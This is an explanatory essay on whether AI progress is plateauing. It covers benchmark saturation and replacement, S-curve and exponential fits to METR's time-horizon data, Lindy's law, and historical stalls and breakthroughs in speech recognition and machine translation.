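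Tools can also raise scores. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, came out in January 2025. The next month, OpenAI's Deep Research agent, which could search the web, scored 26.6 percent, about twice the score of the best model OpenAI listed without such tools. Deep Research also ran on a stronger model, so search accounts for only part of the gain.

### What a top score costs

More spending usually raises a model's score, up to a point. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a single model's results typically level off as it gets more time to reason. On the Standard harness, however, Astra's best run was also the cheapest. A model that works out the rules of a game probably wastes fewer moves, and in one set of runs Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 percent of the levels compared.

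On most tests of professional work, the top score is expensive. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into an index. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 65 points, against a median of 40 for comparable models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that each task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had just announced a lower price per token, but at its highest setting the model wrote nearly four times as many tokens as the median model.

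Eight days after that release, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at about 5 percent of the cost per task. If so, a small gain in score came with a twentyfold fall in cost. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine that involved a substitute model. If Fable had scored, say, 60 percent on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 could be anywhere from 56 to 63 percent, and Astra's lead could be as small as 2.5 points or as large as 10.

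A record set with a very large budget also brings forward the date at which scores pass 80 percent, as the o3 preview did on ARC-AGI-1, and so makes the wait for 95 percent look longer. A model that solves 80 percent of the tasks at a price people will pay comes later, and getting from there to 95 percent may take much less time.

### What it means for a benchmark to saturate

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how often benchmarks stop separating the best models. They began with 190 benchmarks that large developers had used in reports between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those with clear scoring and enough current results. After adding others to fill gaps in the sample, they had 60 text-based benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old.

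They define *saturation* as the point when the top models' scores on a benchmark are too close to tell apart and near the highest score that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. For example, a benchmark on which the top models are tied at 40 percent has stagnated, and a better method may separate them again. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between a solved test and a real plateau.

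To put a number on it, they take the gap between the first and fifth best scores and divide it by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance would produce. Calling the result R, their index is

S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high, and by this standard 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The share was 42.9 percent for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent for those older than five. The rise with age was not statistically significant on its own, but in a joint analysis of all the factors, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects.

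The figure of nearly half needs careful reading because the index does not separately check whether scores are near the test's maximum. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling. On a 500-item test where the top five models score between 92 and 95 percent, the index is 0.85. If they score between 40 and 43 percent instead, it is 0.96, so the test counts as more saturated even though each model fails more than half the items. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their index can pick up stagnation in this way.

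The other difficulty is how they estimate chance. They use the square root of the number of items instead of the full number, to stop very large tests from dominating, so 500 items count as about 22. With the full 500, the index for the scores between 92 and 95 percent drops from 0.85 to 0.02, which moves the test from highly saturated to hardly saturated. In their check, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category after this change, but the order from most to least saturated stayed much the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count. Part of the advantage of large tests also comes from the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error.

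Tests with open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference, though the sample included only four private benchmarks, so only a very large difference would have shown. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age.

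The last points gained on a nearly saturated test may bring steadier answers as well as a few more correct ones, which matters for the kind of reliability that driverless cars needed. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions in 24 variants, with changes such as different wording or random added characters. On an easy set of film reviews, where models scored 95 to 97 percent, their answers stayed the same across all 24 variants for 81 to 94 percent of the reviews. If errors had fallen at random, that would have happened for only about a third to a half of them. Consistency rose closely with the score across the six sets tested. However, a model can be consistently wrong, and the experiment left out the leading commercial models.

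### Replacing solved tests with harder ones

When a test no longer separates the leading models, people who need to compare them move to a harder one. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, in place of SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made the same change in its public tracker, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Within eight months of the first result on SWE-bench Pro, the best score had also passed 80 percent, and OpenAI was auditing the test for the same kinds of fault.

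The ARC series shows how introducing harder tests can hide progress. In the spring of 2025, the record on ARC-AGI-1 was 87.5 percent, and the leading models scored about 3 percent on the new ARC-AGI-2. A year later, the record on ARC-AGI-2 was 84.6 percent, and the record on the new ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5 percent. Someone who looked only at the newest test each year would have seen very low scores both times, on puzzles that ordinary people can do.

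Test designers deliberately choose items that existing models fail, because a new benchmark those models could already pass would be useless. ARC Prize says its test series evolves with AI, and it is considering how its next test might measure open-ended innovation.

Companies then choose which results to publish. People learn little about a new release from a test on which every model scores near 0 or near 100, so companies favour tests in between. In the results Hindustan Times gives for November 2026, the top scores on each test range from 53.9 to 74.6 percent. One of these tests measures how well models control a simulated robot with two arms. Its top score is 64.9 percent, and two months earlier it would have been about 30 percent. If this test follows the others, companies will stop including it in their announcements once models get close to full marks.

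Readers of benchmark announcements will always find AI somewhere between 20 and 80 percent of the way to the top score. This range reflects which tests are in use, and it would be the same whether progress were fast, slow or speeding up.

The same thing would happen in the translation example if, each time a program got 800 of the 1,000 sentences right, the examiners replaced them all with a new set of which it could translate only 200. The published score would move back and forth between 20 and 80 percent for as long as the examiners could find such sentences. Replacing them would be fair, since each new set might well contain things that clients need, just as ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration that the grid puzzles left out. But only a program's score on the old sentences could show whether the last 200 were still unsolved.

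## Predicting a plateau by fitting S-curves

A benchmark score can't rise above 100 percent. A time horizon has no maximum, so people who expect horizons to stop rising look for signs in the shape of the curve. They usually fit an *S-curve*, or *sigmoid*, which rises slowly, then fast, and then levels off. The most common kind is the logistic curve:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the horizon at time t, L is the ceiling, and r sets the speed of the early rise. The *inflection*, t₀, is the point where the curve begins to flatten. The curve is then at half its ceiling, so it has only one doubling left. Well before the inflection, the curve is almost identical to an exponential, which doubles at regular intervals.

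### A new S-curve for each method

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the airspeed record to show how a whole field can level off. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared their limit, and then jets replaced them. Each of three or four generations of engine followed its own S-curve. The last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since 1976. Alexander attributes this partly to money and regulation, which left nobody with enough reason to develop a faster kind of engine.

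Suppose each new engine doubles the record over 15 years and then levels off. If the next engine is ready at that point, the record keeps doubling every 15 years and the chart looks roughly exponential. If the next engine instead arrives 40 years after the last one, the chart has a 25-year plateau. Each engine's curve is the same in both cases, so someone who has studied only the current engine can forecast where it will level off but not how long the field will stay there. Fitting one S-curve to the whole chart assumes that no new engine is coming.

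### METR's series

Most recent arguments of this kind use METR's 50 percent time horizons. The table gives rounded values from Lee for a few leading models, plus METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 min | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h | 3.7 months |
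| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 2 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | at most 5 months |

The last few doubling times are very rough because they compare noisy measurements only months apart, but growth clearly sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. METR found the exponential shape rather than assuming it, since its method calculates each horizon without using the model's release date, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

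A single logistic curve cannot reproduce this speedup. Its proportional growth rate, r(1 − h/L), falls from the start, so its doubling time can only lengthen. Fitting horizons whose doubling time has shortened requires at least two curves.

### The forecast by Ge, Bastani and Bastani

In *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the best-known case for a plateau from METR's data. METR had reported that a logistic fit puts the inflection far in the future. In the paper's first version, from February, Ge et al. fitted their own S-curve to 15 models and put the inflection at June 2025, eight months earlier.

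They proposed a second model, in which capability is the product of base ability, which comes from pre-training, and reasoning ability, which comes from teaching models to think at length before they answer. Each component follows its own S-curve. The fit put the inflection for base ability at 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the inflection for reasoning ability at 6 June 2026, then four months away.

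Their theorem covers any number of components with equally steep S-curves and evenly spaced inflections. The product of these components keeps growing until the last inflection and then levels off. The proof also shows that growth slows in steps, because each component grows almost exponentially before its inflection and is nearly constant afterwards. With three components, the product's exponential growth rate starts at three times that of a single component, then falls to twice, then to the same rate, and finally to zero.

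If the two components were equally steep, growth should therefore have halved after November 2024. Instead, horizons grew faster, so the model can fit the data only if reasoning improved much more steeply than base ability. Ge and colleagues do attribute most of the gains of the previous two years to reasoning.

The theorem applies to a fixed list of components. If researchers add another, as they did with reasoning, growth can continue. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a plateau built in unless a significant breakthrough occurs. Their mathematics gives no reason to think that one won't occur, and they leave it to specialists to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely.

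They also acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, which tends to improve that kind of fit whether or not the model is right. They describe multiplying the two components as plausible but unproven, and say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile rather than offer a rigorous forecast.

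Another caveat is that METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, while the single S-curve minimizes squared errors in the horizon itself. Missing a five-hour horizon by 20 percent is an error of 60 minutes, and missing a four-minute horizon by 100 percent is an error of 4 minutes. After squaring, the first error counts 225 times as much as the second, so the S-curve depends mostly on the few newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing its errors with METR's isn't fair.

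Given these caveats, the conference title is too strong, because if 15 data points can't establish that growth is exponential, they can't rule it out either.

### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

Suppose horizons start at 1 minute and at first double every period. The table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves with ceilings of 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) and 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours).

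| Periods | Ceiling of 1,000 min | Ceiling of 10,000 min | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 |
| 14 | 943 | 6,210 | 16,384 |

The two logistic curves differ by about 5 percent after six periods and 20 percent after eight, even though one has a ceiling ten times as high as the other's. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement at that stage could not distinguish the two curves.

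The lower curve reaches its inflection at period 10, where it is only a factor of two below the exponential. This holds for every logistic curve with a high enough ceiling, because at the inflection it has reached half the height of the exponential it started on. At that point, a forecaster with METR's level of precision could see nothing unusual in the latest model. Several models in a row would give a clearer signal, but by then the levelling would be well under way.

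One reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic curve is that, with data only from the left side of the curve, small differences in the measurements produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. For the same reason, METR can't rule out a ceiling a few doublings ahead.

### How the forecast has held up

The single S-curve from February made a prediction that later models could test. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. An ordinary logistic curve through that point would level off below 4 hours 34 minutes, twice GPT-5's horizon. METR then introduced a larger task set, which METR said slightly changed what the horizon measures. GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks is about 3 hours, so the corresponding ceiling is about 6 hours. (A curve fitted to all 15 models needn't pass exactly through GPT-5, so these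 ceilings are approximate.)

The next table compares that ceiling with two exponentials that start from GPT-5's 3 hours. One uses the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, and the other uses the four months typical of recent models.

| Model | S-curve with June 2025 inflection | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | below 6 h | 5.4 h | 8.5 h | 12 h (5 to 66 h) |
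| Claude Mythos Preview | below 6 h | 6.6 h | 12 h | at least 16 h (8.5 to 55 h) |

The S-curve predicted poorly, but the slower exponential was hardly better. For Opus 4.6, the two forecasts are close together at the very bottom of the interval. These results show that recent growth was fast, and they are evidence against a ceiling near 6 hours, but they are weaker evidence that growth is exponential.

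Opus 4.6's result alone wouldn't settle even the question of the ceiling. The 12-hour estimate already includes METR's March correction, and most other reasonable changes to the analysis lower it further. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public tasks about machine-learning research. Fitting other curve shapes reduces horizons for recent models by up to 35 percent. Two such changes together might bring Opus 4.6's horizon back to about 5 hours.

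The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest tasks probably rank as longest partly because their lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by another 30 percent, with a plausible range of zero to 60 percent.

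Near the edge of the task set, a better record can also lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

The result for Claude Mythos Preview is stronger evidence. Even the bottom of its interval is above 6 hours, which makes it fairly clear that the model is above the supposed ceiling. But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set, which has no task longer than 30 hours, so the result is a very poor estimate of how far above the ceiling the model is.

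Forecasters who expected exponential growth were also too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, and a 20 percent chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Two months later the best measured horizon had already passed 15 hours, though the same warning about precision applies.

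The two-component forecast is harder to judge because it gives nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. METR's old series ended in May with Mythos Preview, before the two forecasts separate, so we can't use it to choose between them. Even if the inflection for reasoning came in June, the flattening would take some months to show.

Evidence from after June mostly points towards continued growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This makes a plateau that began in June less likely for those capabilities, but five months is a short time to detect a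 slowdown.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, and they attributed most of the increase to help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check this. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

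Ge and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to their critics. The abstract of the conference version still says that the inflection has already passed, though the paper's second model depends only on the later inflection being right.

### Calling the top too early

Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but he objects to people using this fact to claim that a particular trend is about to level off. He gives three examples of forecasters who made that mistake.

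United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would flatten out, and in many countries the rates kept falling. Each edition of the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* assumed that new solar installations would level off at about the latest figure, and each year they grew again. Alexander's third example is the S-curve fitted to METR's data, which the next model released exceeded.

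He chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Someone could easily compile a similar list of people who extrapolated a boom just before it ended. But the UN and solar cases do show a particular error. The forecasters repeated the same prediction year after year, moving its starting point each time, without asking what would cause the trend to bend.

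Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the underlying process. An epidemic levels off because it runs out of people to infect, and someone who knows how fast the disease spreads and how many people are susceptible can estimate when that will happen. An aircraft engineer could have calculated the limit of the last type of engine, and an economist could have judged that nobody would pay for its successor.

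The forum post on METR's horizons makes this kind of forecast for AI. Like Ord, it predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning runs out of the early gains that took little compute. If this forecast fails, checking the computing budgets would show why. With an S-curve fitted to horizons alone, we can't tell what is supposed to run out.

### Lindy's law as a default

When forecasters know nothing about the process, Alexander recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. He illustrates it with geysers. If a visitor reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at an extraordinary moment. If the last eruption was 10 minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

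In the simplest form of the rule, a trend that has already lasted *a* years has a chance of *s*/(*a* + *s*) of ending within the next *s* years. Alexander dates the current trend in AI to 2019, so in 2026 it was seven years old and, by this rule, had a 2/9 chance (22 percent) of ending within two years. He says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median, and the average under this formula is infinite.

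The answer depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning won a major image-recognition contest | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019, a common date for the start of large-scale training | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when reasoning models appeared and horizons sped up | 2 years | 50% |

None of these dates is plainly wrong. Someone who thinks of AI progress as a stack of S-curves would probably choose 2024 for the current method and 2012 for the field, and would get very different forecasts for the two.

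"Ending" is ambiguous too. Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, which could include speeding up, as METR's horizons did around 2024. The 22 percent is therefore the chance of any change, and the chance of a plateau must be lower.

Lindy's law does poorly on Alexander's own example. By 1976 people had been flying powered aircraft for 73 years, and the speed record had risen enormously. The law would have given a less than 3 percent chance of the rise ending within two years, just as it ended. An engineer who knew the engines and the budgets could have made a much better forecast.

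Moore's law, by contrast, held up for more than 50 years after Gordon Moore of Intel saw the density of components on a chip doubling about every year, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts. Even this trend changed pace after a decade, when Moore slowed the rate to a doubling every two years in 1975. Lindy's law would have given the trend even odds of ending by year 20 if applied at year 10, and by year 80 if applied at year 40.

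For every trend that ends, the median forecast is too short during the first half of the trend's life and too long during the second. The rule is accurate only on average, for people who look at trends at random moments. But people ask how long a trend will last when it has become striking or when they suspect it is about to break, which are not random moments.

Nobody is completely ignorant about AI progress either, and the figures on chips, power and spending are reason to depart from the default in both directions. The chance of a sudden halt in the next year or two looks lower than 22 percent, because companies have already paid for much of the equipment, and the chance of growth at the present pace for another seven years looks lower than 50 percent.

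Alexander concludes that people who predict a plateau should either present a model of what will cause it or explain why they reject Lindy's law. That is a fair demand, but it applies equally to people who predict that AI will reach a given ability by a given date.

### Marcus's objections and what the horizon measures

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, compares extrapolating AI's exponential progress to seeing a baby double its weight in four months and forecasting a trillion-pound teenager. He expects shortages of chips or energy, or problems that current methods can't handle, to slow AI down. The comparison is a good warning against extending any exponential for long. But we know roughly how much adults weigh and have no comparable figure for AI, so we can't use the comparison to predict when progress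 will slow.

His other objections concern the measure itself. A 50 percent success rate is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work, and he points out that METR's tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80 or 95 percent. He is right, and the 80 percent horizon is a useful check on the claim of a plateau because the best models haven't yet come close to the end of the task set on that measure. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon at about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, up from about 1 hour for Opus 4.6. Marcus says that the 80 percent curve has the same general shape, only lower. The objection limits what users can conclude from the horizons, but it doesn't suggest that the horizons are levelling off.

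Marcus also notes that Mythos Preview is close to the existing straight-line trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Naam's rule of thumb, that straight line corresponds to steep exponential growth in horizons. Five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, so 14 points a year is equivalent to a doubling every 4.3 months. Because horizons grow exponentially, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons to put progress on a roughly linear scale.

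An S-curve fitted to hours and one fitted to index points can thus lead to different conclusions about the same models. If horizons doubled every four months and then every eight, a chart in hours would still curve upwards, while a chart of the index would show progress slowing to half its former pace. Anyone who reports an inflection needs to say which scale they used.

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are unlike ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR had acknowledged: a computer can score every task automatically, none involves working with or against anyone else, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also criticizes the small, unrepresentative group of people whose times set the scale. In January 2026 METR published a warning by one of the original paper's main authors that many people overstate how precise the horizons are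 and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

If such flaws made every horizon ten times too long, the line would shift but its doubling time would stay the same. They affect the forecast of a plateau only if the error grows or shrinks as models improve. Naam thinks it is growing. He estimates that the tasks AI systems complete 80 percent of the time in real research take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while horizons extrapolated from the benchmark trend are more than 30 times longer. A constant gap of that size would put performance on real work about five doublings behind the benchmark, or 20 months at the recent pace. A widening gap would mean AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmark.

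Marcus suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, which help most where a computer can verify the answer. METR's November update somewhat supports this view. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. This poor result comes from a single date, so it can't show whether judgement is improving slowly or has only just begun to improve. Finding out will take repeated measurements on the same tasks, because a curve fitted to software results could keep rising even if judgement doesn't improve.

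## How a new method can solve what earlier ones left

If every translation program so far has failed on the same 200 of the 1,000 sentences, one breakthrough can handle the rest only if it makes most of them solvable at about the same time. This can happen in at least three ways.

A general method can replace many special fixes. If each of the last 200 sentences needs its own hand-written rule, and each rule takes a programmer a week, the work takes almost four years, and a new subject such as medicine needs another set of rules. A program that learns from translated text takes more work to build, but each extra sentence then needs almost none. Such a method often starts out worse than the one it replaces. If it gets 500 sentences right while the hand-written rules get 800, and it improves by 100 a year, the record stays at 800 for three years before it starts to rise. During those years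 the record looks like a plateau, even though the new method is improving.

A single missing ability can also block many cases. For example, a program that processes one sentence at a time can't identify what "it" refers to when the noun is in an earlier sentence. Most of the unsolved cases then share the same hard problem.

A score that counts only complete successes can rise sharply while the underlying skill improves smoothly. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, raising the accuracy of each step from 80 to 99 percent raises the rate of full success from 11 to 90 percent.

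| Success per step | Success on the whole ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 20% | almost 0 |
| 40% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who scored only whole tasks would have seen almost no progress from the first three advances and a little from the fourth. The fifth would have looked like a major breakthrough, even though it was no larger than the others.

### Speech recognition after the reported stall

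Speech recognition is the closest real example of a field stuck at 80 percent. In *Rest in Peas* (2010), Robert Fortner wrote that accuracy on conversational speech had "topped out at 80%" in 2001, while people reached as much as 98 percent. More data and faster computers had made no difference, and Carnegie Mellon researchers found no change when they checked again in 2006. Fortner concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had hit a dead end.

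The claim spread quickly. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* repeated the 80 percent figure, while Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply from the trade press, called Fortner's post poorly informed. The Coding Horror article also contains a small counterexample. In 2004 a man read a poem to his computer's dictation software and got back near nonsense. In 2008 he spent five minutes training the software on his voice and tried again, and it got all but two words right. Dictation by one known speaker is much easier to recognize than conversation between strangers, but it was clearly still improving.

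Researchers measure progress by the *word error rate*, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The standard test, Switchboard, consists of phone calls between strangers on a set topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gathers the figures up to 2015.

| Year | System | Word error rate |
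|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A strong recogniser of the older type | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM (a different evaluation) | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM, with neural networks | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft, with neural networks | 5.8% |

Between 1995 and 2000, errors halved about every four years. From 2000 to 2004, they fell at a pace that would have taken almost 12 years to halve them. That is a severe slowdown, though its size is uncertain because the test changed. Errors kept falling, and the 2004 result is better than the ceiling Fortner described. Fortner's official test results ended in 2002.

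The years from 2004 to 2011 are harder to judge, partly because a plateau in the strict sense requires that work continue, and much of it seems to have ended. According to Fortner, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved its funding to other priorities after accuracy levelled off.

The method that restarted progress came a year after Fortner's essay. Speech recognisers at the time cut the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second and used blends of bell curves, known as Gaussian mixtures, to estimate which speech sound each slice belonged to. Another component then picked the most likely sequence of words. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network and kept much of the traditional design. On one set of phone calls, the error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5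 percent. Both figures are worse than IBM's from 2004 because they come from a simpler set-up on different recordings. By 2015, according to Saon and colleagues, several groups could easily reach 12 to 14 percent on Switchboard with much simpler systems than those of 2004.

Years earlier, Levinson had argued in *Speech recognition technology* that the field needed a revolution in its thinking, while colleagues expected incremental improvements to reach human accuracy. Both views were partly right, since deep learning replaced one component and a long series of small gains followed. IBM reduced its error rate to 8.0 percent by combining several kinds of network with about 2,000 hours of recorded calls and better models of word order.

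Saon and colleagues expected machines to match people within the next decade. Less than two years later, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) claimed in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system had done so. Its error rate on Switchboard was 5.8 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for professional transcribers. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0 and 11.3 percent. Xiong and colleagues noted that the basic network designs had long been known but had only recently become the best ones.

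The claim depended on the human error rate, and estimates of that changed too. Saon and colleagues had used a rate of 4 percent, which Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication" of unclear origin. IBM researchers then ran their own transcription test, which put human error at 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome, according to *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017). By that standard, Microsoft's system made about 60 percent more errors than people on CallHome. IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) called parity on CallHome "a distant dream" and noted that nearly all the training data consisted of calls between strangers.

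That mismatch between training data and users persisted. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers on interviews with Americans and found an average error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Recognisers no longer stalled at 80 percent accuracy on benchmark speech, but they still fell below it for many people.

### Machine translation after Bar-Hillel

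The wait in machine translation was much longer. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, reported that some people thought the field had reached an impasse and was unlikely to get past it without "a radical change in the whole approach". He counted himself among a small but growing minority who were sure that fully automatic translation would never come close to the quality of a qualified translator's work.

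Bar-Hillel's main reason was that computers lacked the background knowledge needed to resolve ambiguities, and he thought nothing like it could conceivably be available to them. For example, someone translating "slow neutrons and protons" into French has to decide whether the protons are slow too, because the adjective goes in a different place if they are. Physicists can usually tell from what they know. Bar-Hillel thought countless other ambiguities depended on this kind of knowledge.

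He also argued against partial solutions with some rough arithmetic. A human translator needs two hours for a page, which 100 scientists then read in six minutes each. If the machine's version takes each of them 12 minutes, the machine saves two hours of translation but adds ten hours of reading. By his figures, though, the machine saves labour whenever a page has fewer than 20 readers. Most web pages and messages that people translate by machine today have one reader, so the largest use of imperfect translation is one he hadn't considered.

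Bar-Hillel called speculation about machines that would learn to translate "premature" at best. In 1966 an American government committee issued a discouraging report on the whole field, and most US funding ended. Hand-written rules continued to work in narrow areas such as Canadian weather bulletins. The method changed radically around 1990, when IBM researchers built a program that learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Google launched a translation service using this statistical approach in 2006. Ten years later it switched to neural networks, which cut translation errors by an average of 60 percent in Google's own comparison on simple, isolated sentences.

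Bar-Hillel was right about the impasse, and "premature" was a fair word for ideas that took almost 30 years to work. But he wrongly assumed that every future method would share the limits of rules and dictionaries. Learning from huge amounts of text gave programs a usable substitute for much of the knowledge he thought they could never have. The method was also general, since the same program could learn French or Chinese from different data. In 2017, Google researchers designed the transformer, a neural network for translation that became the basis of today's large language models.

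In 2018, Microsoft also claimed human parity in translating Chinese news articles. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk soon showed that professional translators preferred the human translations more strongly when they judged whole documents instead of single sentences. Machine translation's main yearly competition published its 2024 findings under the title *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* and its 2025 findings under the title *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*.

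The usual tests don't cover much of what remains unsolved in machine translation. Google Translate covered 243 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages after a large expansion in 2024. These include nearly all the widely spoken ones, but most of the others have hardly any translated text for a system to learn from. Long documents and literary style are still difficult. A modern system's mistakes also read as smoothly as its correct sentences, a danger Bar-Hillel pointed out in 1960.

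### Reasoning models

The most important recent breakthrough came from a change in how developers train language models. Until 2024, developers trained models mainly to imitate text and then to give answers that people rated highly. Getting such a model to write out its steps already helped. In 2022, Google's PaLM went from 18 to 57 percent on a set of school math problems when its prompt included worked examples. But the finished solutions that models learned from rarely contained false starts, so models had little chance to learn how to recover from one.

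OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of this kind in January 2025. To make its R1-Zero model, DeepSeek gave a pre-trained language model mathematics and programming problems but no examples of good reasoning. A program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. The model's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it checked and revised earlier steps more often.

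Learning to check its work can make a model much more reliable, even if it gets no better at first attempts. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of steps right the first time, then finds and repairs 95 percent of its mistakes. Only 1 percent of steps stay wrong, so a ten-step solution succeeds 90 percent of the time instead of 11. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is less true of real errors, but it shows why a modest new skill could bring progress on tasks that had seemed stuck.

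Tasks with long solutions and definite answers improved most. On the same AIME problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 12 percent and o1 averaged 74 percent. Performance on abstract puzzles and long programming tasks also improved within months. Writing changed much less, and in OpenAI's own tests, people did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for some language tasks.

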